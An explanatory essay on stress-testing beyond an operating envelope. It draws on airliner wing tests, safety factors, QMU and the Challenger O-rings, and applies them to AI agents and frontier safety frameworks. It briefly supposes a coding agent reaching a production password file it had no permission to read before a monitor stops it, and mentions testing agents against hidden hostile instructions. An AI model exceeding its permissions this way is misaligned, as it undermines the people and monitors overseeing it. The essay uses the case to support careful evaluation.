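# Testing a system beyond its operating envelope as evidence for deployment

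## What tests beyond the operating envelope are and what they can show

Testing beyond the operating envelope means running a product under conditions harsher than any it should meet in use, and taking the result as evidence of how it will behave in use. Manufacturers of aircraft, pumps and electronics do this routinely. Developers and evaluators of AI systems now run similar tests, in which they remove a model's safeguards, put the model under pressure, or alter it so that a rare failure happens often enough to measure. How strongly such a test supports deployment depends on what the tester wanted to learn and how the test conditions relate to those in use.

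Most of the vocabulary comes from tests like the one Boeing ran in 1995, when it loaded the wings of a 777 airliner on the ground, far past anything expected in flight, until they broke. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines limit load as the maximum load expected in service, and ultimate load as limit load multiplied by a factor of safety. Under the current rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the same code, that factor is normally 1.5 for large airliners, and the structure must carry ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. According to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, the structure withstood the required 150 percent of the highest loads in service. The wings broke at 154 percent, according to the caption to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*.

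The operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For an airliner's structure, it is a region on a graph of airspeed against load factor, which is the ratio of the aerodynamic force on the aircraft to its weight. Under the eCFR rules, the structure must be strong enough at every combination on or inside the boundary, and the same graph sets the limits within which pilots may fly. For a heavy airliner, the upper boundary must be at a load factor of at least 2.5. The journalist Dominic Gates reported that Boeing's later test of the 777X applied loads equivalent to a manoeuvre at 3.75 g, which is 1.5 times that minimum, and that normal flight reaches 1.3 g at most. The edge of the envelope is therefore already well beyond normal flight, and a test beyond the envelope starts from that edge.

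A test's stress variable is the condition it raises, here the load on the wing. The margin is the distance from the worst condition expected in service to the condition at which the system fails, or to the highest condition it has been shown to withstand. The 777 wing's margin was 54 percent of limit load. Gates reports that Boeing stopped the equivalent 787 test at 150 percent of limit load without breaking the wings, so that test established a margin of at least 50 percent but did not find the breaking point.

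A failure mechanism is the process that produces a failure, and one failure, such as a wing snapping, can have several. A wing panel may buckle under a single heavy load, or it may crack slowly under thousands of light ones, which engineers call fatigue. A wing that passes the heavy-load test could still resist fatigue poorly, so Boeing ran a separate fatigue test, in which hydraulic actuators simulated taxiing, manoeuvres, gusts and cabin pressure for 120,000 flight cycles, or three design lifetimes. The flight cycle is the exposure unit in that test, meaning the unit engineers divide the number of failures by to get a failure rate. Elsewhere the exposure unit may be a device-hour, a mile, a query to a language model or one run of an AI agent.

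### Showing that a system holds at a set level

Engineers test systems beyond the operating envelope for different purposes, and people often cite a result from a test done for one purpose as though it served another. The wing test is an example of testing whether a system holds at a level set in advance.

A proof test takes the unit that will go into service beyond its operating envelope. A crane lifts more than its rated load, or a gun fires an over-pressured cartridge, and an inspector then looks for damage. A pass clears only the unit tested. In an ultimate-load test, one specimen represents a whole design and never enters service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Proof of Structure* (2014) notes that these tests often leave significant permanent deformation.

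How much a pass shows about the rest of the fleet depends on how well the specimen and the test loads represent real aircraft and their loads. The FAA lists both the specimen and the test loads as matters to review. A pass also depends on structural analysis for its meaning, because proving an airliner's strength by tests alone is usually impractical. Most of the evidence comes from the analysis, and the test validates it. If the measurements disagree with the predictions, the manufacturer should find out why, even if nothing broke.

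If the specimen breaks at 120 percent of limit load, it has failed the requirement, but it has also carried every load expected in service, so the break does not show that the aircraft is unsafe inside its envelope. The design has less than the required allowance for things that testing a single specimen cannot reveal, such as weaker material in another airframe. The FAA advises the manufacturer to investigate the cause, and the amount of further testing depends on how well the manufacturer understands the failure.

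The survival of a few test units does not establish a failure rate. If a design were so inconsistent that one airframe in five would break below ultimate load, a single specimen would still pass four times out of five, and three specimens would all pass about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Even knowing the one-in-five figure exactly would not be enough to work out how often wings break in service, because that also depends on how often service loads come near ultimate load.

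### Finding how and where a system fails

A highly accelerated life test (HALT) raises stress, mostly temperature and vibration, until a prototype fails. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of how to make US defence systems more reliable, describes HALT as a method for discovering weaknesses while the design can still change, and adds that the results are "not intended for reliability assessment" because the tests are short and the stresses extreme. Despite its name, HALT does not measure how long a system will last, and many of the failures it provokes are unlikely to occur in normal operation.

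These tests have no pass mark. Engineers run them to find failures, then trace each failure to its root cause. Suppose a solder joint cracks at a level of vibration that no customer will produce. The crack may be irrelevant, or it may point to a heavy, poorly supported component that would work loose over five years of ordinary use. Engineers can tell which only by understanding the mechanism. The number of failures doesn't help, because it mostly reflects how hard and how long they pushed the system. If nothing fails, they have learned only that this particular search found nothing up to the stresses their equipment could reach.

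One test can serve both purposes in turn. The 777 test checked a requirement up to 150 percent, then continued to the breaking point at 154 percent. Boeing also loaded a separate 787 wing box, the main load-carrying structure of the wing, past 150 percent until it broke. FlightGlobal quoted the head of 787 development as saying that the box failed where Boeing had expected. Failure in the expected place is more useful evidence than the breaking load alone, because it supports the analysis on which the rest of the strength case relies.

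### Gathering failures faster to estimate a rate

Good products fail too rarely for a test of reasonable length to catch many failures. An accelerated life test makes failures happen sooner. One method is to keep the stress at its normal level but run the product more of the time, as when a manufacturer runs a household appliance 24 hours a day. Boeing used this method in the 777 fatigue test, completing 120,000 cycles in about two years. At the average of about 700 flights a year that Boeing gives for the 777, that many cycles would take about 170 years of service. Because Boeing tested only one airframe, the result is good evidence of durability but doesn't establish a failure rate for a fleet.

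The other method raises the stress itself, and it needs a model that links failure times in the test to failure times in normal use. The estimate can be no more accurate than that model, and the National Research Council warns that a first guess at the model may prove invalid in many cases. The method works best where one failure mode dominates and depends on a single stress, so engineers mostly apply it to components and seldom to whole systems.

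Failures in such a test are used to estimate a failure rate, so one more or one fewer does not decide whether the product is acceptable. The closest thing to a pass is an estimated rate that meets the requirement even after allowing for uncertainty. A failure should count toward the estimate only if its mechanism also occurs in service. If the test oven melts a plastic housing that would never melt in a customer's kitchen, that failure should be excluded. A test with no failures can still set an upper bound on the rate, but the bound may be too high to be useful.

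### Writing the envelope down

These results mean little until someone has stated the envelope that the test went beyond. The statement can be short. The two tables below use figures invented for illustration, and the first is for a water pump.

| Condition | Stated range | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Clean water, no particles above 0.5 mm | Millimetres |
| Liquid temperature | 5 to 60 °C | Degrees |
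| Outlet pressure | Up to 10 bar | Bar |
| Shaft speed | Up to 2,900 revolutions per minute | Revolutions per minute |
| Running time between overhauls | Up to 8,000 hours | Hours |
| Safeguards in place | Relief valve set at 11 bar; thermal cut-out on the motor | Fitted or not |

The second is for a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands until it finishes a programming task.

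| Condition | Stated range | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | Bug fixes and small features in the company's own Python code | None (a list) |
| Tools | File editor, test runner, command line inside an isolated container | None (a list) |
| Permissions | May write to a working branch; may not merge code or read production passwords | A rough order, from reading to writing to administering |
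| Task length | Up to 200 actions or two hours | Actions, hours |
| Number of runs | Up to 50,000 a month | Runs |
| Safeguards in place | No internet access; a monitor checks each command; a person reviews each change | On or off |

The number of runs matters a great deal, though it is easy to leave out because it does not describe any single run. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs will almost certainly not appear in a trial of 1,000, but at 50,000 runs a month the company should expect about six a year. The safeguards need a row because an agent without its monitor is outside the envelope, just as a pump without its relief valve is. A test without the monitor can be very informative, but its failure count does not describe the agent with the monitor running.

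*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a formal version of such a table. Its "agent operational envelope" includes the actions the agent may perform, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must hold in every run, and the regulations that bind its decisions. The paper also proposes a certificate that ties the test evidence to a particular version of the agent, which is sensible because developers update agents often. However, the definition mixes conditions with requirements, which is a drawback. The permitted actions and subjects are conditions of use, while the safety properties are criteria for success. In the wing test, the load is the condition and no failure for three seconds is the requirement. Separating the two makes it easier to say which one a test has changed.

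Some agents will not fit in a table of this size. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools those tasks need, from general-purpose agents, which take on an open-ended set of tasks. For a general-purpose agent, the first row could be extended indefinitely, so a tester who wants to go beyond the envelope has trouble saying where the envelope ends.

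### The operational design domain

Makers of self-driving cars call the operating envelope the operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

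Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle operates safely within its operational design domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the domain, the remedy may be to narrow the domain. The pump and the coding agent can be restricted in the same way. A company whose agent does badly on long tasks can deploy it only on short ones, provided the evidence for short tasks is good enough.

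Regulators have also taken up the idea. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley noted that the draft emphasized defining the operational design domain.

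### Units and laws

The scale columns in the two tables show the main difference between physical products and AI systems. Nearly everything about the pump has a unit, and often there is a known law too, such as the one that relates temperature to the speed of a chemical reaction. An engineer can say that a test ran at 1.5 times the rated pressure, and can usually explain why a casing that holds at 15 bar will hold at 12. Harder conditions for the coding agent usually have neither a unit nor a known law. Nobody can say how many times harsher a hostile instruction hidden in a file is than a confusing bug report. An agent that resists the instruction may still mishandle the bug report, which may cause a quite different failure. Task length and number of runs do have units, but testers have to find out from data how the failure rate changes with them.

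The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* recommends testing AI systems by defining the operational design domain, building scenarios that approach or exceed its boundaries, and measuring how performance degrades. Its examples include trading algorithms in extremely volatile markets and diagnostic systems given borderline cases. It also acknowledges that covering all the boundary conditions is difficult and that the results may not generalise to new scenarios.

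For aircraft, the FAA accepts proof by testing alone where no reliable method of analysis exists, but the test loads must then cover all the critical design loads. AI evaluators mostly lack a reliable method of analysis too, and they have no agreed list of critical loads. These gaps matter least in a search for failures, such as HALT, because a weakness is worth knowing about however the stress is measured. Showing that a system holds at a set level of stress requires a defensible way to define that level. Estimating a failure rate in normal use from failures under harsher conditions is harder still, and the National Research Council names accelerated life testing, a technique for doing this, as one that applies only to hardware.

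## Choosing which condition to raise and by how much

A tester can raise any condition listed in a written envelope, but most conditions make a poor test of any particular worry. The pump described earlier could run with hotter water, at higher pressure or speed, or with grit in the liquid. The coding agent could face longer tasks, wider permissions or files containing hostile instructions. The tester has to choose among these and decide how far past the normal level to go.

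### Choosing the condition

A stress variable should drive the failure mechanism that worries the tester, and failures should increase steadily as the tester raises it. The tester should be able to measure the variable, and it should not introduce a new failure mechanism below the highest level the test will reach.

Testers easily neglect the first requirement because a harder test seems better. If the pump's owner worries that grit will wear out the seal, running clean water at 15 bar mostly tests the casing. Similarly, a company that worries about its agent obeying instructions hidden in files learns little about that risk by giving it longer bug-fixing tasks, even if the agent fails more often on them.

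Raising a condition can also make failure less likely. Internal pressure stiffens a thin-walled tank, much as gas stiffens an unopened drinks can, so a tank under extra pressure resists buckling better. Where pressure helps a structure resist a failure mode, NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) requires engineers to use the minimum expected pressure and apply the safety factor only to the other loads. A similar problem could arise when evaluators test an AI agent with hostile instructions. The agent may recognise a blatant attack more easily than a subtle one, so a tester who makes the attacks more blatant could see fewer failures and wrongly conclude that the agent is robust.

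The number of attempts an attacker gets is a better choice. Anyone can count attempts, and the chance of at least one success cannot fall as the attacker makes more attempts. Sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are, is also a number, but a tester would still have to show that it meets the other three requirements.

New failure mechanisms are the hardest problem to rule out in advance. Water near its boiling point forms vapour bubbles inside a pump, and the bubbles pit the metal as they collapse. A pump that fails this way at 95 °C may not do so at its rated 60 °C. Similarly, a coding task can become so long that the agent's earlier work no longer fits in the text the model can take in at once, which never happens in a task of normal length. The test itself can also cause damage. Cracks in glass grow under stress, particularly in moist conditions,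 so NASA requires engineers to unload a glass part as quickly as possible after a proof test and to choose surroundings that limit unrealistic crack growth.

A tester can check whether raising a condition changes how the system fails by testing at several levels and examining the failures at each one. Suppose pump seals show the same wear pattern at 12, 14 and 16 bar, but at 18 bar the casing cracks. A tester who wants to estimate how quickly seals wear out should stay below 18 bar. A tester looking for weaknesses, as in HALT, can keep raising the pressure, because the cracked casing also reveals a weakness.

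### What a margin has to cover

How far to raise the condition depends on what could make service harsher, or the product weaker, than the designer assumed. The four main causes are variation in load, variation in strength, wear, and errors in the model that predicts the first three.

Loads sometimes exceed the worst that designers expected. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen list several airliners that broke up in flight after exceeding limit load, including a BOAC Boeing 707 that met a gust well beyond its design limit in 1966. Others survived, including a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes in 1985. Those on board experienced as much as 5 g before the captain regained control. Strength also varies, because parts made from the same drawing differ slightly in thickness and material, and wear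 weakens them over time. The calculated loads and stresses may also be wrong.

Engineers disagree about what the factor of safety should cover. Zipay and colleagues say it covers accidental loads above limit load, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. They say it does not cover errors in the structural analysis, variation in material properties or manufacturing mistakes. Each of those needs its own remedy. For example, engineers can account for variation in material properties by using a statistically low value for the strength of the metal before applying the factor.

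Other sources list more reasons for the factor of safety. In *Factor of Safety* (1978), a history of US Air Force practice, Muller and Schmid quote a 1939 explanation that ties the factor to fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variation in material thickness. The European space standards body ECSS (2019) says its factors cover uncertainty in mechanical properties and manufacturing, "but not a lack of engineering effort".

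The disagreement matters because two teams can count the same margin twice. If the loads team relies on the extra 50 percent to absorb severe gusts, and the stress team relies on it to absorb errors in a computer model, the structure has less protection than either team believes. The spare strength may well absorb an error it was never meant to cover, but Zipay and colleagues regard that as luck. Their narrow reading is safer because it requires each team to deal with its own errors first.

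### Why a factor of 1.5 has no fixed meaning

A short calculation shows how much the spread matters. Suppose the load on a part averages 100 units and parts of this design have an average strength of 150, a ratio of 1.5. The part fails if the load exceeds its strength, so the relevant quantity is strength minus load, which averages 50.

If load and strength vary independently and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), their difference is also normally distributed. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 10, the difference has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. The average difference of 50 is then 3.54 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of failure (a difference below zero) is about 1 in 5,000. If the standard deviations are 20 for load and 22.5 for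 strength, the difference has a standard deviation of 30.1. The average is then only 1.66 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 20.

The table adds two further cases, one for wear and one for a model that underestimates the load.

| Case | Mean load | Mean strength | Standard deviations (load, strength) | Chance that load exceeds strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little variation | 100 | 150 | 10, 10 | 1 in 4,900 |
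| Wide variation | 100 | 150 | 20, 22.5 | 1 in 21 |
| Little variation, worn part | 100 | 130 | 10, 10 | 1 in 59 |
| Little variation, load underestimated by a tenth | 110 | 150 | 10, 10 | 1 in 430 |

To bring the wide-variation case back to 1 in 5,000, the designer would need a mean strength of about 206, or a factor of just over 2. Better quality control could achieve the same result by narrowing the spread, without a stronger part.

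Aircraft rules remove some of this ambiguity by applying the factor to limit load rather than average load, but the chance of failure still depends on where limit load is set. Zipay and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which every airframe is exactly strong enough for ultimate load and loads follow a normal distribution. If limit load is set two standard deviations out, a factor of 1.5 puts ultimate load at three, and about one load event in 740 exceeds it. If limit load is set three standard deviations out, the same factor lowers that to about one in 290,000. Cutting the factor to 1.4 in the second case makes failure roughly four times as likely.

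These figures show how sensitive the result is, but they are not reliable forecasts. They depend on the far end of the bell curve, where there are few measurements, and the loads in a severe thunderstorm may not follow that curve.

### Dividing the margin by the uncertainty

Assessors of US nuclear weapons use a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which includes uncertainty in its result. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so its laboratories have to judge reliability from experiments on parts, old test data and computer simulation. Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore developed QMU in the early 2000s to organise that judgement.

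For each critical step in a weapon's operation, the assessors choose a quantity that must stay above a threshold. The first stage, for example, must release enough energy to set off the second. The margin, M, is the best estimate of that quantity minus the threshold. The uncertainty, U, combines the possible error in the estimate with the possible error in the threshold, including errors in the simulation. A ratio M/U well above 1 supports confidence in that step. If the ratio is close to 1, the assessors need more margin or less uncertainty.

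The two parts with a factor of 1.5 both have an M of 50, but their ratios of M to U are very different. If U is two standard deviations of the difference between strength and load, the ratio is 50/28.3, or 1.8, for the part with little variation and 50/60.2, or 0.8, for the part with wide variation.

The ratio depends on how U is defined. If another team defines U as one standard deviation, the second part's ratio rises to 1.7 with no change in the part. Assessors also have to use judgement to estimate some of the uncertainty, especially the error in a simulation they cannot check against a full test, and no estimate of U will include a failure mechanism that nobody has thought of. The method still has an advantage over a fixed factor because it requires the assessor to write down an uncertainty that other people can challenge.

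### How engineers arrived at the standard factors

The 1.5 rule for large airliners appears in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Strength and deformation* (2010), and the matching rule for helicopters is in the eCFR. Neither includes a reason for the number, and the number's history shows that no one derived it from a target failure rate.

In the 1920s, US designers generally assumed a safety factor of 2.0, meaning an aeroplane could carry twice the greatest load it would probably meet. Muller and Schmid describe this as an opinion based on limited flight data. Test pilots soon reached loads that left a smaller margin. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled 7.8 g in a fighter designed not to fail below 8.5 g, a ratio of about 1.1. Another fighter, the PW-9, later reached 9 g against a design figure of 12 g, a ratio of 1.33.

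Instruments on the PW-9 flights showed that the tail loads were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that the factor should be 2.0, which would limit flight loads to half the design loads, and recommended stronger tails. A second report assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the same measurements fitted it. The reports reached different conclusions because they assumed different factors, and Muller and Schmid call the assumption of 1.5 statistically weak.

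The US Army Air Corps adopted a factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then aeroplanes were regularly flying at up to two-thirds of their design loads without harm. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules in the 1930s, favoured 1.5 because it permitted pilots higher loads than 2.0 would. He also observed that the factor had been worked backwards from existing designs, so it imposed no penalty on aeroplanes already flying. The Air Corps was using the factor for tails before it adopted a new aluminium alloy whose breaking strength was about 1.5 times the stress at which it bent permanently. Both histories therefore reject the popular explanation that engineers took the factor from the alloy's properties.

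The factor has lasted because aeroplanes built to it have mostly held together, and because the Air Corps fixed the flight envelope at about the same time. The envelope gave pilots a limit they were not to exceed, so the factor multiplied a definite load. The 1920s factor of 2.0 had meant little without that limit, because nothing stopped a pilot from using up most of the margin in a sharp pull-out.

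Spacecraft engineers settled on a slightly lower factor, 1.4. According to Zipay and colleagues, it came from a study for the booster of the X-20, a US Air Force spaceplane. The engineers meant it for that booster only, and they paired it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. Later NASA programmes kept the 1.4 but lowered the second factor to 1.0. They compensated for the thinner margin with other safeguards, such as updating the ascent software for conditions on launch day. In the 1990s, a working group of structural engineers from across the agency agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures, with or without a crew. They judged that a lower factor would save too little weight to justify the added risk. By one formula based on old aluminium aircraft, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4 percent of structural weight.

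The resulting standard sets different factors for design and for testing. NASA specifies these minimum values, in which the design factor applies to breaking strength:

| Structure | How engineers test the design | Design factor | Design test factor | Proof test factor for each flight unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | On a separate test article | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.05, for propellant tanks and solid rocket cases only |
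| Metal | On the unit that will fly | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.05, for propellant tanks and solid rocket cases only |
| Composite, near joints and changes of thickness, where safety depends on it | On a separate test article | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Composite, near joints and changes of thickness, where safety depends on it | On the unit that will fly | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Unpressurised glass, robotic missions | By proof test | 3.0 | None given | 1.2 |
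| Pressurised glass, robotic missions | By proof test | 3.0 | None given | 2.0 |
| Unpressurised glass, robotic missions | By analysis only | 5.0 | None given | None |

Engineers use a higher design factor where they trust their stress calculations less, such as near composite joints, where stresses are hard to calculate, and in glass, which always contains flaws. They use a lower test factor when the unit has to fly afterwards, because a test at 1.4 could damage it. But a test at 1.2 doesn't directly check whether the structure would hold at 1.4.

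NASA says that projects proposing to skip strength tests generally need larger factors, but that a larger factor does not by itself justify skipping the test. Zipay and colleagues found engineers using a factor of 2.0 to justify not testing structures. They trace this habit to particular exceptions on earlier programmes, which spread until people took them for a rule.

Documents also define "margin" differently. NASA defines the margin of safety as the strength divided by the required strength, minus one. By that formula, the 777 wing has a margin of less than 3 percent (154 divided by 150, minus one), but its margin measured from limit load is 54 percent. Anyone comparing margins from two documents needs to check the baseline each one uses.

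Pressure vessels are the clearest example of testing well below the design margin. Under the main American code, published by ASME, a manufacturer normally fills a new vessel with water and raises it to 1.3 times its maximum working pressure, with a correction if the metal will be weaker at its working temperature. The design factor against bursting is about 3.5. The European directive requires at least 1.43 times the maximum pressure, or 1.25 times a figure corrected for temperature, whichever is greater. If the manufacturer has to test with gas, the American code lowers the factor to 1.1 to protect the people running the test, because compressed gas stores far more energy than water and a burst would be much more violent.

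### The Space Shuttle's factor of three

A factor of safety is meaningful only if the system works as designed at the expected load. NASA managers overlooked this before the *Challenger* accident of January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and they were not designed to erode. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded them, once to a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so the managers claimed a safety factor of three.

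The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, objected in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He compared the ring to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without any cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beams were not supposed to crack. The rings were not supposed to erode either, so erosion showed that something was happening that the designers had neither intended nor understood. Nobody could say that the next ring would erode only a third of the way through.

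Feynman also examined the formula that engineers used to predict the erosion. It was a curve fitted to test data, and some of the data points lay at twice the predicted value. On that evidence alone, erosion twice as deep as predicted was quite possible. The managers had calculated a margin from a single observation and left out the uncertainty.

A developer could make the same mistake with an AI agent. Suppose a coding agent with no permission to read production passwords finds the file that holds them, and the monitor stops it three steps before it could do any damage. Those three steps don't count as a margin, because the agent has already done something the design was supposed to prevent. Until the developer knows why, the developer has no basis for saying the agent will stop at the same point next time.

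### Buffers in frontier safety frameworks

AI developers have to decide how far to go when they test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They test the model before release, but users later find better prompts and connect it to better tools. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that a system's risks shift with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or work in steps) and the setting in which people use it. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it. Testers therefore have to make some allowance for a stronger system than the one they have.

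Developers describe these allowances in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing catastrophic risks. The earliest ones used fixed numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computation used in training, with better methods counted as extra computation. Anthropic also aimed for its tests to give warning at a level sixfold below the level of concern. A model just short of the warning level at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern. OpenAI's first framework, a draft from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

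Judgements about particular models have largely replaced these multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for full testing, alongside six months' accumulated improvement in fine-tuning and related methods. It replaced the sixfold buffer by asking staff to judge whether a model was far enough below a threshold and to forecast informally how much its results might improve before the next round. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, is a complete rewrite built around Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

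Other developers allow for later improvement by making the test itself harder. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, testers use the model's most capable settings, a version that rarely refuses requests and the best scaffolding then available. The company treats the result as a lower bound on what users may eventually achieve. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets an alert threshold to warn that a model could reach a critical capability before the next evaluation. It allows more frequent tests or a lower threshold if progress speeds up.

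The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model could do, and safeguards that people get around. These are close to the engineer's list of loads, strengths and model error. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

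In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Without a stated limit, an outsider can't work out how much margin a developer has left.

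### The case for a fixed buffer, and the missing unit

A fixed buffer is easy to check. If a developer has promised to test at every fourfold increase, an outsider with access to the records can see whether it did. With a standard like "far enough below the threshold", a developer can much more easily persuade itself that it has complied, particularly when a competitor is about to release something. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, and that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A fixed number would at least make such weakening visible. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as 1.5 was, but that is not a serious objection.

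The stronger objection is that capability has no agreed unit. A sixfold buffer in effective compute is useful only if six times the compute adds a predictable amount of dangerous skill. That increase might raise a model's success rate from 10 to 15 percent on one task and from 10 to 70 percent on another. A new tool could produce the larger jump with no extra training. Buffers measured in months use a unit everyone accepts, but the amount of progress in a month varies. If a buffer is too large, the developer may hold back a harmless model or add safeguards it does not need.

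Aviation's experience suggests that a rough number can work under certain conditions, which AI developers mostly do not meet. NASA requires that service environments and limit loads be well defined before anyone applies its safety factors. No framework can yet define the most capable set of tools that users will attach to a model next year. Aircraft designers also had decades of flights, and some crashes, to check the 1.5 factor against. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, so developers cannot count on learning from accidents in the same way.

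Developers can still measure part of the allowance. They could test an older model with the tools available at its release and again with today's, and record how far its score rises. Suppose the past year's tools added 12 percentage points, and other sources of error could add 8 more. If a new model scores 20 percent and the danger level is 50 percent, the margin is 30 points and the uncertainty is 20, a ratio of 1.5. These figures apply only to the test used, and next year's tools may add more than last year's did. But a reviewer can dispute the 12, the 8 or the 50 separately, which is harder to do with an overall judgement that the model is far enough from danger.

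## Loading hardware to its required strength and to failure

Aircraft makers load one airframe to show that a design is strong enough. Gun makers overload every gun before they sell it, and electronics makers stress a few prototypes until they break. Surviving means something different in each of these tests, although the procedures look alike.

### Loading one airframe

An ultimate-load test often uses a nearly complete aircraft that will never fly. Boeing used the second 777 off the assembly line, according to its *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. A computer-controlled rig applied half a million pounds of force to each wing, bending the wings up, down and asymmetrically.

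The test has to load the whole structure, not only the wings. AviationPros' *Boeing 777X's Fuselage Split Dramatically During September Stress Test*, a reprint of a 2019 *Seattle Times* article, describes how the 777X was loaded. Weighted pulleys bent the wings up by more than 28 feet, about three times the most they should bend in normal flight. The rig also pushed the nose and tail down with millions of pounds of force. The bending squeezed the underside of the fuselage, as a severe manoeuvre would. Boeing also chose to pressurise the cabin to about 10 pounds per square inch, which this test does not usually require.

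Engineers raise the load in stages and watch the measurements. FlightGlobal reported that Boeing loaded the 787 wing box in steps of 10 percent to limit load and then on to 130 percent. Boeing then increased the load steadily until the box broke.

The Code of Federal Regulations sets different standards for limit load and ultimate load. At limit load the structure may bend, but the bending must not interfere with safe operation or leave harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load permanent deformation is acceptable, but the structure must support the load for at least three seconds. This prevents a structure that is already giving way from passing because the load reached the required level for an instant. (The caption to Boeing's film of the 777 test gives four seconds.) Dynamic tests, which reproduce real loads as they rise and fall, are exempt from the three-second rule. A static test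 must include the full bending that the load causes, because a bent wing can carry its load differently from a straight one.

### Extending one result to a fleet

A manufacturer cannot apply every critical load to its one specimen, because the first ultimate load may bend the specimen permanently. Certification therefore relies on "analysis supported by test", as Boeing's head of 787 development put it in Air & Space's *Then & Now*.

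In practice the manufacturer builds a computer model of the structure and checks it at several scales. Tests of small pieces, such as joints and access holes, help confirm the material strengths used in the model. Limit-load tests on the whole structure then show whether the load spreads through it as the model predicted. Engineers can run many of these tests because limit load should not damage the specimen. They apply ultimate loads in only a few cases, and the FAA allows them to combine several loads in one test, each the most severe for a different part of the airframe. If the measurements match the predictions, the engineers use the model to check the conditions they did not test.

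A good match can also cover later versions of the aircraft. The FAA's guidance suggests that the original test may be enough for a heavier version with correspondingly thicker parts and larger fasteners, if the materials and layout stay the same. A version with different spacing between the wing ribs may need some further testing. A design with unfamiliar materials or a new arrangement of parts normally needs its own tests to ultimate load.

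The test specimen might be stronger than most of the fleet, which is one reason designers use low values for material strength in their calculations. A manufacturer that relies on testing alone cannot make that allowance in a calculation, so it has to raise the test load instead. For a metal part with no backup load path, the FAA accepts an extra factor of 1.15, so the part must carry 1.5 × 1.15, or about 1.73, times limit load. A structure with several load paths doesn't need this correction, because a weak piece can pass some of its load to neighbouring pieces.

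### The 777, the A380 and the 777X

Boeing and Airbus have both broken large airliners close to the required load.

| Aircraft and year of test | Load at failure (percent of limit load) | Compared with the required 150 percent | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777, 1995 | 154 | 2.7 percent above | The wings |
| Airbus A380, 2006 | 145 | 3.3 percent below | Both wings, between the engines |
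| Boeing 777X, 2019 | 148 | 1.3 percent below | Fuselage skin under the aircraft, just behind the wing |

Published accounts of these tests do not always agree. In the caption that describes the 777 rig, Boeing also claims that the structure could withstand more than twice its design limit, which is hard to reconcile with wings that broke at 154 percent. The lower figure is the credible one, since it appears both elsewhere in Boeing's own material and in the *Seattle Times* article.

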